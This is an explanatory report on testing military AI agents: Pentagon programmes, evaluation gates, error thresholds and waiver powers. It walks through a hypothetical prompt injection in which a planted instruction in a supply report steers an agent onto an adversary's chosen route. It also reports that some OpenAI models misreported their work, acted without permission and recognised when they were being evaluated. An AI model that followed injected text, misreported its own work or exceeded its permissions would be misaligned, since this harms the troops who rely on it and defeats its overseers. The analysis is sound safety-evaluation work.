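# Evaluation gates for military AI agents: mission tests, prompt-injection suites and drift monitoring

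## Military AI agents and the decision to field them

A military AI agent is a language model used by an armed force, together with software that lets it use tools, keep a memory and take several steps towards a goal. A language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which takes in text and produces text. It can answer a general question about fuel supply on its own, while an agent can also look up the stocks, compare them with what units have asked for, and write a delivery order. During 2026 the United States gave such agents to office staff, deployed some on a live Army network, and announced others to help commanders plan operations and weigh targets.

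Before an agent starts work, someone with authority has to decide that it is good enough for the job, and later they have to decide that it still is. An evaluation gate is a point at which that decision depends on stated evidence meeting a stated criterion, unless a named authority waives this requirement. The main evidence comes from tests under mission conditions, staged attempts to hijack the agent through the text it reads, and alarms that warn when conditions have moved away from those tested.

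### How an agent works

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a generic agent. The central part is an orchestrator, which is software that runs a loop. It sends the model a goal, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to use a tool, such as a database search. The orchestrator carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model, which picks the next step. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software stops it. Memory holds the working text of the current task and often notes from earlier ones, so an officer coming on shift may take over an agent that carries context from the previous shift. Some orchestrators also hand parts of a task to other agents.

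An image classifier does much less than an agent. The Pentagon's Maven programme uses computer-vision models to find and mark objects in satellite or drone pictures. A tester can show such a model ten thousand pictures that people have labelled and count its errors. A chatbot is harder to test because no list covers everything a user may ask, but it stops after each answer and waits for a person. An agent continues, using its output from one step as input to the next, and some of its outputs are actions, such as running a query, changing a record or sending a message.

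Small errors can therefore compound. If an agent gets each of ten independent steps right 98% of the time, it will get all ten right about 82% of the time. A real agent's steps depend on one another, so this figure is only a rough guide. A wrong unit of measure at step two can spoil every later step, or the agent may catch the error at step five.

Memory also makes agents harder to test. Testers examine a test article, which is an exact configuration of model, instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps notes is a different test article a week later, even if nobody has declared a change. They base this on the design of agents and on 240 documented testing practices. They tested no agents themselves, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may have solutions that outsiders cannot see.

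### What the Pentagon is fielding

The public record mixes official statements, press reports and commentary, and these do not all support the same conclusions.

The largest system by number of users is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In March, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Google's agents would follow for a workforce of three million, starting on unclassified networks (Bloomberg, *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work*, 2026). Six weeks later, another official said that staff had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026). In June, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now also calls itself, reported over 1.6 million users and hundreds of thousands of agents.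 ChatGPT and Grok, cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, joined the portal on 31 August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). By late September, the portal had more than 2 million users in a single week, according to an official cited in Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

Those numbers measure uptake, not how well the agents work, and the Pentagon may not fully know that either. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reports that an unnamed intelligence security official said keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

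Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on 25 June 2026, is much closer to combat. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Pacific, Southern and European regional commands are partners, and the contractors include Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Lumbra, a smaller newcomer. The first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's trade-press report *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

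Officials insist that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That is an important limit, but the agents still have plenty of influence, because an agent that chooses which sources to search partly determines what the commander learns. Richard and colleagues even call this a transfer of decision rights.

The same announcement promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during development and fielding, but names no test, criterion or result. According to the August commentary *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the Pentagon requires itself to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, but missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network. The commentary adds that the Pentagon had said nothing since about the projects' status.

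Outside experts disagree about how much agents can do. Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP cited by Defense One, argues that a model performs a limited amount of computation for each token (the fragment of a word it reads or writes), so it will make errors on tasks that require more. This is a fair warning about a model alone, but an agent can pass a hard calculation to ordinary software, though the model must still make the right request and use the answer properly. Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, told the same outlet that he had seen agents compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon. He worries about a confident agent with no log of its actions and no person responsible for the decision.

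In the war with Iran, known as Operation Epic Fury, American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The platform combines many intelligence feeds on one map and lets a user go from a detected object to a strike order without changing systems. Anthropic's model Claude powered its language functions at the time, though the Pentagon has since set out to replace it. Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that the system, with Claude integrated, was in wide use against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry make the strongest claim, citing a newspaper report, that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets.

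The use of Maven in the campaign is well supported. Claude's contribution to the choice of targets is much less certain, and CSIS attributes even its use in the war to press reporting. These accounts also do not establish that Claude worked there as an agent. Maven includes a tool called Maven Agent Studio, which gives users assistants with their own information and tools, but a language model can also be used just to summarise a document or answer a single question.

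On 9 March, with the campaign already under way, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo to make Maven a formal acquisition programme. Bloomberg reports that, according to the memo, this status will enable rigorous standards for testing and evaluation. That promise came after Maven was already in use in combat, though others may well have tested it earlier, and parts of it date back years.

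Army Cyber Command set up a team in April 2026 to build agents for defined cyber jobs. In October its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said the agents train, operate in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of a working environment), and then move onto the Army's part of the military network while people check their work. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes him on learning how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time" and reports his statement that none of the agents had strayed. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports him saying that a human remained in the loop for all of the work at that point and that headquarters was deciding "daily and weekly" what agents might do alone, each of which is a small fielding decision. Eubank described a careful routine but gave no error rate at which an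 agent would be allowed more freedom.

Other projects are at an earlier stage or less visible. The Marine Corps is testing a network of agents for battalions and smaller units that have lost contact with higher command, according to Report's *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency's summary of a review by the US Government Accountability Office. An agent that a Pentagon team built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, the team's leader said in November, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. That saving is impressive if the work was as good as before, but it is not clear from the figure whether it was. Public evidence about performance remains thin, even as the organisation grows. In December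 an internal memo set deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, as reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Testing, prompt injection and drift

Richard and colleagues distinguish testing, evaluation and the decision to field, which people often confuse. Testing produces data about a system under stated conditions, and evaluation means judging those data against criteria. Whoever decides whether to field the system weighs that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule, and normally works outside the test organisation. A commander may therefore have good reason to field an imperfect agent, provided the testers have clearly reported its imperfections.

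Armed forces test systems in two broad ways. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults and fix them while still building the system. In operational testing, real users work with the system under realistic conditions, before or during fielding, to find out whether it helps them do their job.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in something the model will read, such as a report or a web page, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. The attacker does not need to break into the agent itself, because a language model receives both its orders and the material it reads as text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

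Drift occurs when a fielded system's inputs, surroundings or behaviour change after testing in ways that may make the test evidence unrepresentative. It can occur without an attacker or any mistake by the testers. It can also occur when the agent behaves exactly as before but its surroundings change.

### An invented example: the resupply agent

The agent in this example is invented, as are its brigade, reports and errors. It reads the supply reports that units send twice a day, works out which units need fuel, water, food or ammunition, and drafts convoy orders. A logistics officer approves, corrects or rejects each draft.

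The invented agent has six tools, and its work is realistic enough. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven was spreading into logistics, readiness and supply-chain data. In MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), the Defense Logistics Agency's chief information officer said the agency is preparing its supply data for AI and dealing with inconsistent practices that have made the data hard to share.

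| Tool | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| Unit supply reports | Read them all, including the free-text remarks | Alter a report or reply to a unit |
| Depot stock database | Read quantities on hand | Reserve or release stock |
| Vehicle and road status | Read which trucks and roads are available | Assign a truck or close a road |
| Route calculator | Request distance, time and fuel use | Contact an outside mapping service |
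| Notes file | Read and add notes that carry over between shifts | Change its own instructions |
| Drafts folder | Write a convoy order for approval | Send an order to anyone |

Only the officer can release an order, so the agent cannot move a truck, but its permissions are broader than they look. At the same November event where the leader of the 101st Airborne project spoke, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom warned that an AI system with access to maintenance, supply, readiness and deployment data could infer which units were about to struggle, even if no single document contained that assessment. A resupply agent's notes file could end up containing a very similar assessment.

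Suppose a unit asks for 2,000 gallons of fuel and the agent drafts an order for 2,000 litres. The convoy would arrive with about a quarter of what the unit needs. Tests on realistic resupply tasks are the way to find out how often the agent makes unintentional mistakes like this.

Suppose an adversary gains control of one unit's reporting account and plants an instruction in the remarks of a report. The agent follows it and drafts a route along a road the adversary has chosen. Ordinary reports contain no such text, so the agent could pass hundreds of ordinary tests and still fail here. To test for this failure, testers have to attack the agent deliberately with a suite of prompt-injection trials.

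In the last case, the agent fails without anyone making a mistake or attacking it. The brigade leaves its training area for combat and its vehicles burn fuel three times as fast, but the agent keeps estimating demand from notes it made in quieter weeks, so its drafts fall a little further short each day. Even accurate test results from the training area could fail to reveal this problem, so someone has to monitor the agent in service and set an alarm for drift.

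In all three cases the officer sees a tidy draft with a plausible load and route. An officer with time to open the original reports would probably catch the error in gallons, but one with forty drafts waiting at the end of a night shift is much less likely to. The planted route may look sensible to anyone who does not know why the agent picked it.

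## What makes a test a gate

A test becomes a gate once five things are specified: which version of the agent is being tested, what the test should prove, what result counts as a pass, who decides, and what happens if the agent fails. Suppose the invented brigade gives its resupply agent 400 old supply reports, and three of the orders the agent drafts contain an error that would have harmed a unit. Unless those five things are specified, the testers can't say whether the agent passed.

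| Part | What it settles | For the invented resupply agent |
|---|---|---|
| Test article | The exact configuration under test | This model version, these instructions, six tools, the notes file as it stood that morning |
| Claim | What people must believe before they field the system | Units can safely act on orders that the agent drafts and an officer approves |
| Criterion | The result that counts as a pass, fixed before the test | Fewer than 0.5% of approved orders contain a harmful error |
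| Authority | The person who can approve, refuse or waive | The brigade commander |
| Consequence | What follows from a failure | The agent stays off the live network and staff draft the orders |

The pass criterion has to be set before the test, because a team that has already seen three errors in 400 will be tempted to choose a limit of 1% so that the agent passes. It is just as important that a failed test can delay deployment. If the agent goes live on the planned date whatever the result, the test only provides information. A gate can allow waivers, provided that a named person signs each one knowing which criterion the agent missed. The Pentagon's own rules include waiver powers.

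Army Cyber Command's sandbox routine has several of these parts, but without a published error rate an outsider cannot tell what result would keep an agent in the sandbox.

### Benchmarks, red teams and official reviews

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets people compare systems. *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) describes benchmarks that score a model on qualities such as reasoning and factual accuracy within a chosen field, often as a percentage. Callahan works for Scale AI, which builds benchmarks, so he has an interest in their use. Scale AI and CSIS made one that tests language models on foreign-policy crises written by experts. The models recommended escalation more readily for the United States or Britain than for China, Russia or India. A planning staff should know about this bias before it uses one of these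 models, but a score alone doesn't determine whether to use the model. The staff could turn the benchmark into a gate by setting the largest bias it would accept and rejecting any model that exceeds it.

A red team plays the adversary and tries to make a system fail. Callahan wants military red teams to try to trick planning systems into breaking the law of armed conflict, and he expects operators to use the findings to learn where a system is weak. A red team mainly produces a list of failures. If it gets the resupply agent to draft a dangerous route, it has proved that this can happen. But it picked the attack because it looked promising, so the commander learns little about how often the agent would draft such a route in an ordinary week. A red team that finds nothing may have run out of time. Red-team findings can still form part of a gate if someone decides beforehand which ones would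 block fielding.

A security authorisation is already a gate, since an official can refuse it and keep the system off a network. However, it covers the safety of networks and data, not the quality of the agent's work. ChatGPT and Grok are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data on GenAI.mil, which establishes what staff may type into them but not whether the answers are right. A security check can also miss attacks. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, warn that a penetration-testing team may look only for familiar software flaws and never examine whether slightly altered input could cause an AI model to make a serious mistake.

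In a legal review of a weapon, lawyers assess whether armed forces can use it lawfully, for example whether they can direct it at soldiers and not at civilians. According to Callahan, long-standing American policy requires legal reviews of new systems, and he wants those reviews to use test results. Reliability matters to the lawyers too, but a lawful system can still perform poorly. The resupply agent might never receive a weapons review because it is not a weapon, and writing 2,000 litres instead of 2,000 gallons in a draft would not violate the law of war.

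Kapusta and Jin's team, which includes staff of the Pentagon's AI office, complains that the offices for testing, safety, security and ethics have traditionally worked separately and used different terms. Developers repeat tests and write several versions of the same report, while every office can miss a weakness that spans more than one of these areas.

### How low the error rate must be

A simple criterion compares the benefit of each plan, B, with the loss from a harmful error, L. If a share p of plans contain such an error, the average gain per plan is B − pL, which is above zero only if p is below B/L. For the brigade, B might be one hour of staff time and L a loss as bad as 200 wasted hours, so p would have to be below 1/200, or 0.5%.

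This calculation includes the benefit B even when a plan is harmful. If harmful plans bring no benefit, the limit becomes B/(B + L), or 0.498%, so the difference hardly matters here.

The brigade's three errors in 400 runs give an error rate of 0.75%. This is above the limit, but 400 runs are too few to establish whether the true rate is above or below it.

The brigade should count the errors that reach a unit. If an agent errs in 2% of its drafts and the officer catches three out of four errors, 0.5% of the orders are harmful. At the end of a night shift, the officer may catch only half. Then 1% are harmful, twice the 0.5% limit, even though the agent hasn't changed. The brigade therefore has to test the officer and the agent together.

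Testers can measure p but not L. L is a judgement about what fuel, time and lives are worth in a particular operation, so the commander who answers for the result should make it. The people who bear the loss should also have a say, because the staff save the hour while the drivers and the waiting unit take the risk.

With L at 50 the limit rises to 2%, and with L at 1,000 it falls to 0.1%, so an office under pressure to field the agent can get it through by lowering L instead of improving it. L therefore has to be written down before the test. Kapusta and colleagues ask developers to establish how stakeholders will judge whether risks are acceptable, but they don't prescribe a level of risk.

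A single value for L also hides differences between errors. Suppose 1% of orders contain a small error with a loss of 10, and 0.05% send a convoy into an ambush, with a loss of 2,000. The average loss per order is 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, which is more than the benefit of 1, so the agent should stay out of service. About nine-tenths of that average loss comes from the ambush error, which happens once in 2,000 orders.

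Averages work badly for irreversible losses. Hours saved on 2,000 orders do not make up for a lost convoy crew, and a brigade that runs out of fuel during an attack may not survive to benefit from later savings. Errors can also cluster, so one planted instruction might spoil every draft on a single night while the yearly error rate stays under 0.5%. A separate, much stricter limit suits such cases better than a larger L. Removing a permission is often better still; the resupply agent, for example, cannot send an order regardless of its score.

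Keeping an agent out of service can also lead to deaths. Tired officers make mistakes, and a late order may leave a unit without water. The 0.5% limit is based on comparing the agent with no plan, but the alternative is usually a plan written by people. Suppose the staff make harmful errors in 2% of their orders, and the agent's orders are worth 1 more than theirs because they arrive sooner. The agent is then the better choice at any error rate below 2% + 1/200, or 2.5%.

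That is a fair argument for fielding an imperfect agent only if someone has measured the staff's error rate under the same conditions. Without that measurement, urgency can be used to justify fielding almost any agent. The brigade could also limit the agent to drafting orders for food and water while the staff continue to write the ammunition orders.

### The assurance case

An error rate measures how a system performed in a test, but the commander needs to know how it will handle next month's orders. An assurance case connects the two through a claim about the system, evidence for the claim, and an argument for why the evidence supports it.

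For the resupply agent, the claim might be that fewer than 0.5% of approved orders in the coming month will contain a harmful error. The evidence would be the recorded test runs. In the argument, the testers would have to explain why the old reports resemble the ones units will send next month, why the officers in the test were as busy as those on a real shift, and why the agent in service is still the one they tested. If any of these explanations is wrong, the commander cannot rely on the claim, even if every test result is accurate.

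Kapusta and colleagues build their process around such cases. Developers first write down the system's scope, the claims, the kinds of evidence they will need, and how people will review and accept the case. They then test and improve the system until the relevant stakeholders accept it. After fielding, they monitor it, and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes. The top claim is always that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk while it operates within its defined scope, so the case does not cover an agent operating outside that scope.

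This is a sensible order of work, and it puts the review method before the results. The weakness is in the definition of success, because a system counts as assured when stakeholders have enough confidence and have accepted the case, and stakeholders can be confident but wrong. The framework is also a proposal, and Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes will need more detailed steps before they can apply it.

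### Eight assumptions behind the tests

Richard and colleagues argue that the weakest part of assurance cases for military agents is the argument that test results will hold in the field. For their August 2026 study, they screened 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, focusing on American, British and NATO practice, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at which stage of a system's life and against what criterion.

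They then identified what each method assumes about the test article, counting an assumption only if the description stated or directly implied it. They found eight assumptions, which they grouped into four clusters. They also interviewed about a dozen of their own contacts from operational testing, procurement, AI evaluation and military policy. The examples in the table's last column are invented.

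| Cluster | Assumption | How the resupply agent could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into groups and sample each group | Two fuel orders look alike, but one unit is about to attack |
| Specifiability | Testers know in advance what inputs the system will get | The agent chooses which free-text remarks to read |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and systems stays fixed | Someone connects a new depot database after the test |
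| Stability | Repeated trials sample one stable process | The same reports lead to different convoy plans |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The notes file grows while the version number stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent starts to favour units in combat without an order to do so |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | A second agent plans escorts for a different departure time |
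| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and step in | The officer has forty drafts and a few minutes |

The first assumption shows why more testing may not help. Testers never try every situation, so they group similar ones and test a few from each group to represent the rest. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that proposes two moves. One sends a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The other moves the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who files both under "reassign a unit" may test only the harmless move.

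The evidence on composability includes a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by using two models together, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker combined the models on purpose, so the 43% figure does not predict how often a military system would fail, but the experiment does show that good results for two parts do not guarantee a good result for the whole.

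Richard and colleagues conclude that agents weaken all eight assumptions. Even if the claims are clear and the results accurate, completing every required test may not show a programme how the agent will behave in service.

According to the study, testing can still support narrower claims about an agent if the methods mature. Testers might show that an agent works in one bounded role, judge each step it takes as well as its final answer, have software check dangerous actions against fixed rules before the agent can carry them out, and measure how much its behavior varies from run to run. The study sets out ten such claims for the first three clusters. The evidence then needs an expiry condition and an owner, so the decision to field the agent has to be made repeatedly.

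The study names supervisability but leaves open how to assure it, because the evidence would have to come from experiments with human operators, and its documents do not cover such experiments. This is a large gap for the resupply agent, whose main safeguard is an officer reading its drafts.

The study relies on public documents, which miss much of what experienced testers do. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments, so they mostly judge how well each assumption holds by reasoning about how agents work. They give good reasons to doubt that test results predict performance in the field, but they don't estimate how far off a result is likely to be.

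The gap could be small for a narrow agent. If the brigade wiped the notes file after every shift and froze the list of tools, two of the eight assumptions would largely hold again. But the agent would lose the memory that makes it useful to the next officer on duty.

### Two decisions by AI developers

Commercial developers face similar decisions before they release a model. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned an October launch. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed in two areas: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools even when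 this might be unsafe. The model was also less "lazy" than its predecessor, and Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task gets difficult.

The test article and the claim are fairly clear, and the consequence still applied despite the awkward timing, a day before OpenAI's developer conference. The company acted as the authority and judged its own product.

The criterion is less clear. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reports its work, but gives no figure for the bar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the previous model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. A rule that no new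 model may do worse than its predecessor would be easy to check, but it is not clear that OpenAI had one.

The decision also covered only public release, where Jain said the bar is particularly high. Mint reports that many of the publicly known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never planned to release. An armed force could make the same mistake by requiring a gate only before combat use, while agents in a "pilot" already work on live data.

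Seven weeks later OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to passages from the company's safety report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports its work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it is investigating why.

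Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. The two findings may come from different tests, so the release does not prove that OpenAI lowered its standard. If the company had published a number in September, anyone could have compared it with the November results.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was under evaluation. A model that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test, so its results may not predict how it behaves in the field.

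Anthropic changed a different part of its gate, the consequence of a bad result. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026, and under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company can run the same tests on the same models as before, but its response to a bad result now depends partly on how close its rivals are, which no safety test measures.

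The argument for the change is serious. If a careful developer stops and a careless one carries on, the world may be no safer, just as keeping an agent out of service can lead to deaths. Armed forces will hear the same argument whenever an adversary fields an agent first. But if a brigade wrote this exception into its own gate, the 0.5% limit would no longer apply once the enemy had a resupply agent too.

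## Military rules that require testing, and the powers to waive them

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It requires much of the evidence a commander would want about an agent, but it excludes the kind of AI that agents use. Paragraph 1.1.b leaves out generative AI, which includes every language model on GenAI.mil, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The Pentagon's chief operational tester approved the manual in December 2024, with a promise to update it once test procedures for these kinds of AI mature.

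Thirteen months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed testing among the areas where "blockers" slow AI adoption, and ordered the creation of a board that can waive many of the department's own rules. A team fielding an agent may therefore face fewer AI-specific test requirements than one fielding software that spots trucks in photographs.

### What the manual requires

The manual focuses on supervised learning, where a model learns from examples people have labelled, such as pictures marked "truck" or "no truck". Developers train the model on one set of data and tune it on another. They share a third set with the testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The testers also hold independent test data that the developers never see. This data must contain no examples from the other sets and should resemble real operations, including bad inputs and conditions new to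 the model.

A developer who has seen the test cases can build a system that handles little else. The invented brigade could give its developer 400 old supply reports and withhold another 400 for testing, including some from a unit that mixes up gallons and litres. The withheld set loses value with use, because a developer who learns which reports caused errors can fix only those cases. The manual provides for a set that grows over time. With an agent, testers would also have to reset the notes file between runs, or the agent could carry answers from one run into the next.

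Testers must also evaluate the model inside the complete system, together with the people who use it. They measure how often the system does something unintended, how well users can predict its behaviour, and whether users notice and react when it goes wrong. The manual also calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators. For the brigade, that would mean studying officers as they review drafts at the end of a night shift. These measures are sensible, but the manual sets no pass mark for them.

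Live-fire testing traditionally means shooting at a vehicle or aircraft to find out whether it and its crew would survive. For AI systems, the manual adds attacks on the data and the model. Testers must include data poisoning (tampering with the data behind a model), evasion (deceiving a working system), and attempts to get information out of the system through interrogation and extraction. The list does not include prompt injection. A tester could argue that it counts as evasion, which the manual defines broadly, but a programme office would have no clear duty to run an injection suite.

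The requirements continue after fielding. The test strategy must include a plan for spotting changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more testing, and the programme manager must set the criteria that trigger that testing. Test organisations must enable timely detection of data drift, and support automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

Restoring an earlier version helps after a bad update, but not when the brigade goes to war and burns more fuel. The resupply agent has not changed, so last month's version would make the same mistake. The brigade would need the safer mode, in which staff estimate demand themselves.

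The manual describes good evidence, but it is not a complete gate because it has no general error limit. Each programme sets its own performance requirements, so a poor system could pass a weak requirement even if the testers followed every paragraph of the manual.

### What the exclusion leaves uncovered

Paragraph 1.1.b does not exempt agents from all testing. The manual's parent document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), sets the general policy for operational testing. According to *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a web page from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the instruction covers all systems that the Pentagon obtains through its acquisition system. An office that bought the resupply agent would still have to do some operational testing. The AI-specific parts, such as withheld data, counter-AI attacks and drift detection,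 would not be required, though careful testers could include them.

The exclusion was defensible in 2024 because testers had no mature procedures for generative AI, and a detailed manual based on guesses could have given commanders false confidence. Richard and colleagues found in 2026 that agents still weaken the assumptions behind established test methods. But the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil a year after the manual took effect.

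There is no clear sign that the Pentagon has since closed the gap. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no changes to the manual between December 2024 and April 2026, but this is weak evidence because the log also omits the manual's original release. The Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), which took effect in February, sets procedures for cyber testing during development and does not replace the operational manual.

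The test rules probably offer even less coverage of agents that staff build for themselves. The rules concern acquired systems, which include the portal and the models but not an agent that a sergeant assembles in an afternoon. It is therefore hard to see which official would have to order a test of that agent, or of the many thousands like it.

The 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and requires realistic testing of them. Its strictest part applies, with some exceptions, to weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must review and approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent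 military need, but not the legal review.

Those are named people with the power to refuse, and a named person also holds the power to waive. A planning agent normally falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon system. If Agent Network leaves the choice of targets to people, as officials insist, it falls outside at least the strictest part. The directive also exempts cyber capabilities, so it does not cover Army Cyber Command's agents.

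A Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems (2025) treats the directive as part of the policy background. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers AI more widely and supports engineers who test systems during development. Guidebooks do not create the duty to test. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon-sponsored information centre, instructions and manuals set out what is required, while guidebooks give practitioners detail on how to do it.

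Under the operational test manual, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) also issues methods and best practices for testing AI and helps develop common tools. The manual refers testers to the Responsible AI Toolkit for details of the Pentagon's ethical principles. An agent's developers could use all of this material, but the manual that makes parts of it compulsory does not apply to them.

| American rule | What it covers | Who can approve or waive | The invented resupply agent |
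|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | AI-enabled and autonomous systems, without generative AI or reinforcement learning | The director of operational testing approves exceptions for systems on an oversight list | Outside |
| DoD Instruction 5000.98 | Systems that the Pentagon acquires | The programme's decision authority decides whether it proceeds | Inside, if the Pentagon acquires it as a system |
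| DoD Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Three senior officials approve many autonomous weapons; the deputy secretary can waive their review | Outside, since it is not a weapon |
| The 2025 guidebooks | Testing during development | No approval needed, since they are advice | Useful but optional |

### The 2026 strategy and the power to waive

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He told the CDAO to arrange with suppliers to get the latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also told officials to remove obstacles in testing, certification, data sharing, contracting and hiring. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive "non-statutory requirements", which are the department's own rules rather than laws passed by Congress.

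The language has been blunter since then. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers in testing and other areas now count as "operational risks", and that "we are blowing up these barriers".

The board cannot waive federal law, which requires major weapon programmes to complete initial operational testing before full-rate production. But few agents will be major weapon programmes, and most of the rules that might apply to an agent are departmental, so the board can waive them.

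It is less clear what happens when the board and the test office disagree. Under the manual, the director of operational testing approves exceptions for systems on the oversight list. Hegseth's memo gives the board its waiver power without mentioning the director. Hegseth also ordered a deep cut to the director's staff in May 2025, leaving fewer people to examine programmes or contest waivers.

The under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, sets up the waiver board and receives monthly progress reports on the priority AI projects, including Agent Network. His office published the guidebook on developmental testing and now includes the CDAO, which has to speed up adoption. This arrangement is meant to settle disputes quickly, and it can. But it also gives an official under pressure to deliver projects on time control over the power to relax their tests.

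Hegseth ordered measurements of deployment speed for the priority projects, and of usage and mission impact for AI systems generally. Future funding will depend largely on the usage and impact figures. Impact could include the harm from errors, if the CDAO defines it that way. Usage could be a misleading measure, since tired staff may use an agent heavily because it spares them from checking.

A waiver can be a responsible decision. The brigade commander might need the agent before testers have finished checking its routes, and could sign a waiver that names the missing test, requires an officer to plan every route by hand and expires in 60 days. The commander would then know what was missing and could limit the damage. Hegseth's memo does not require the board to record the missing evidence, inform the commander or set an expiry date, though the board may do these things anyway.

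The 30-day target can also leave enough time for testing. When a new model comes out, the brigade could run it on 400 stored supply reports. An officer who spent six minutes on each draft would need 40 hours to review the results. That fits easily within 30 days if the brigade has already collected the reports, worked out acceptable orders and built the test software. Testing within 30 days would be much harder for an agent that helps plan a campaign, because one realistic exercise can take days and experts may disagree about the right plan.

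### What the auditors found

On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, published a review of responsible AI at the Pentagon. The GAO surveyed officials about ten projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to the NPR report *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026).

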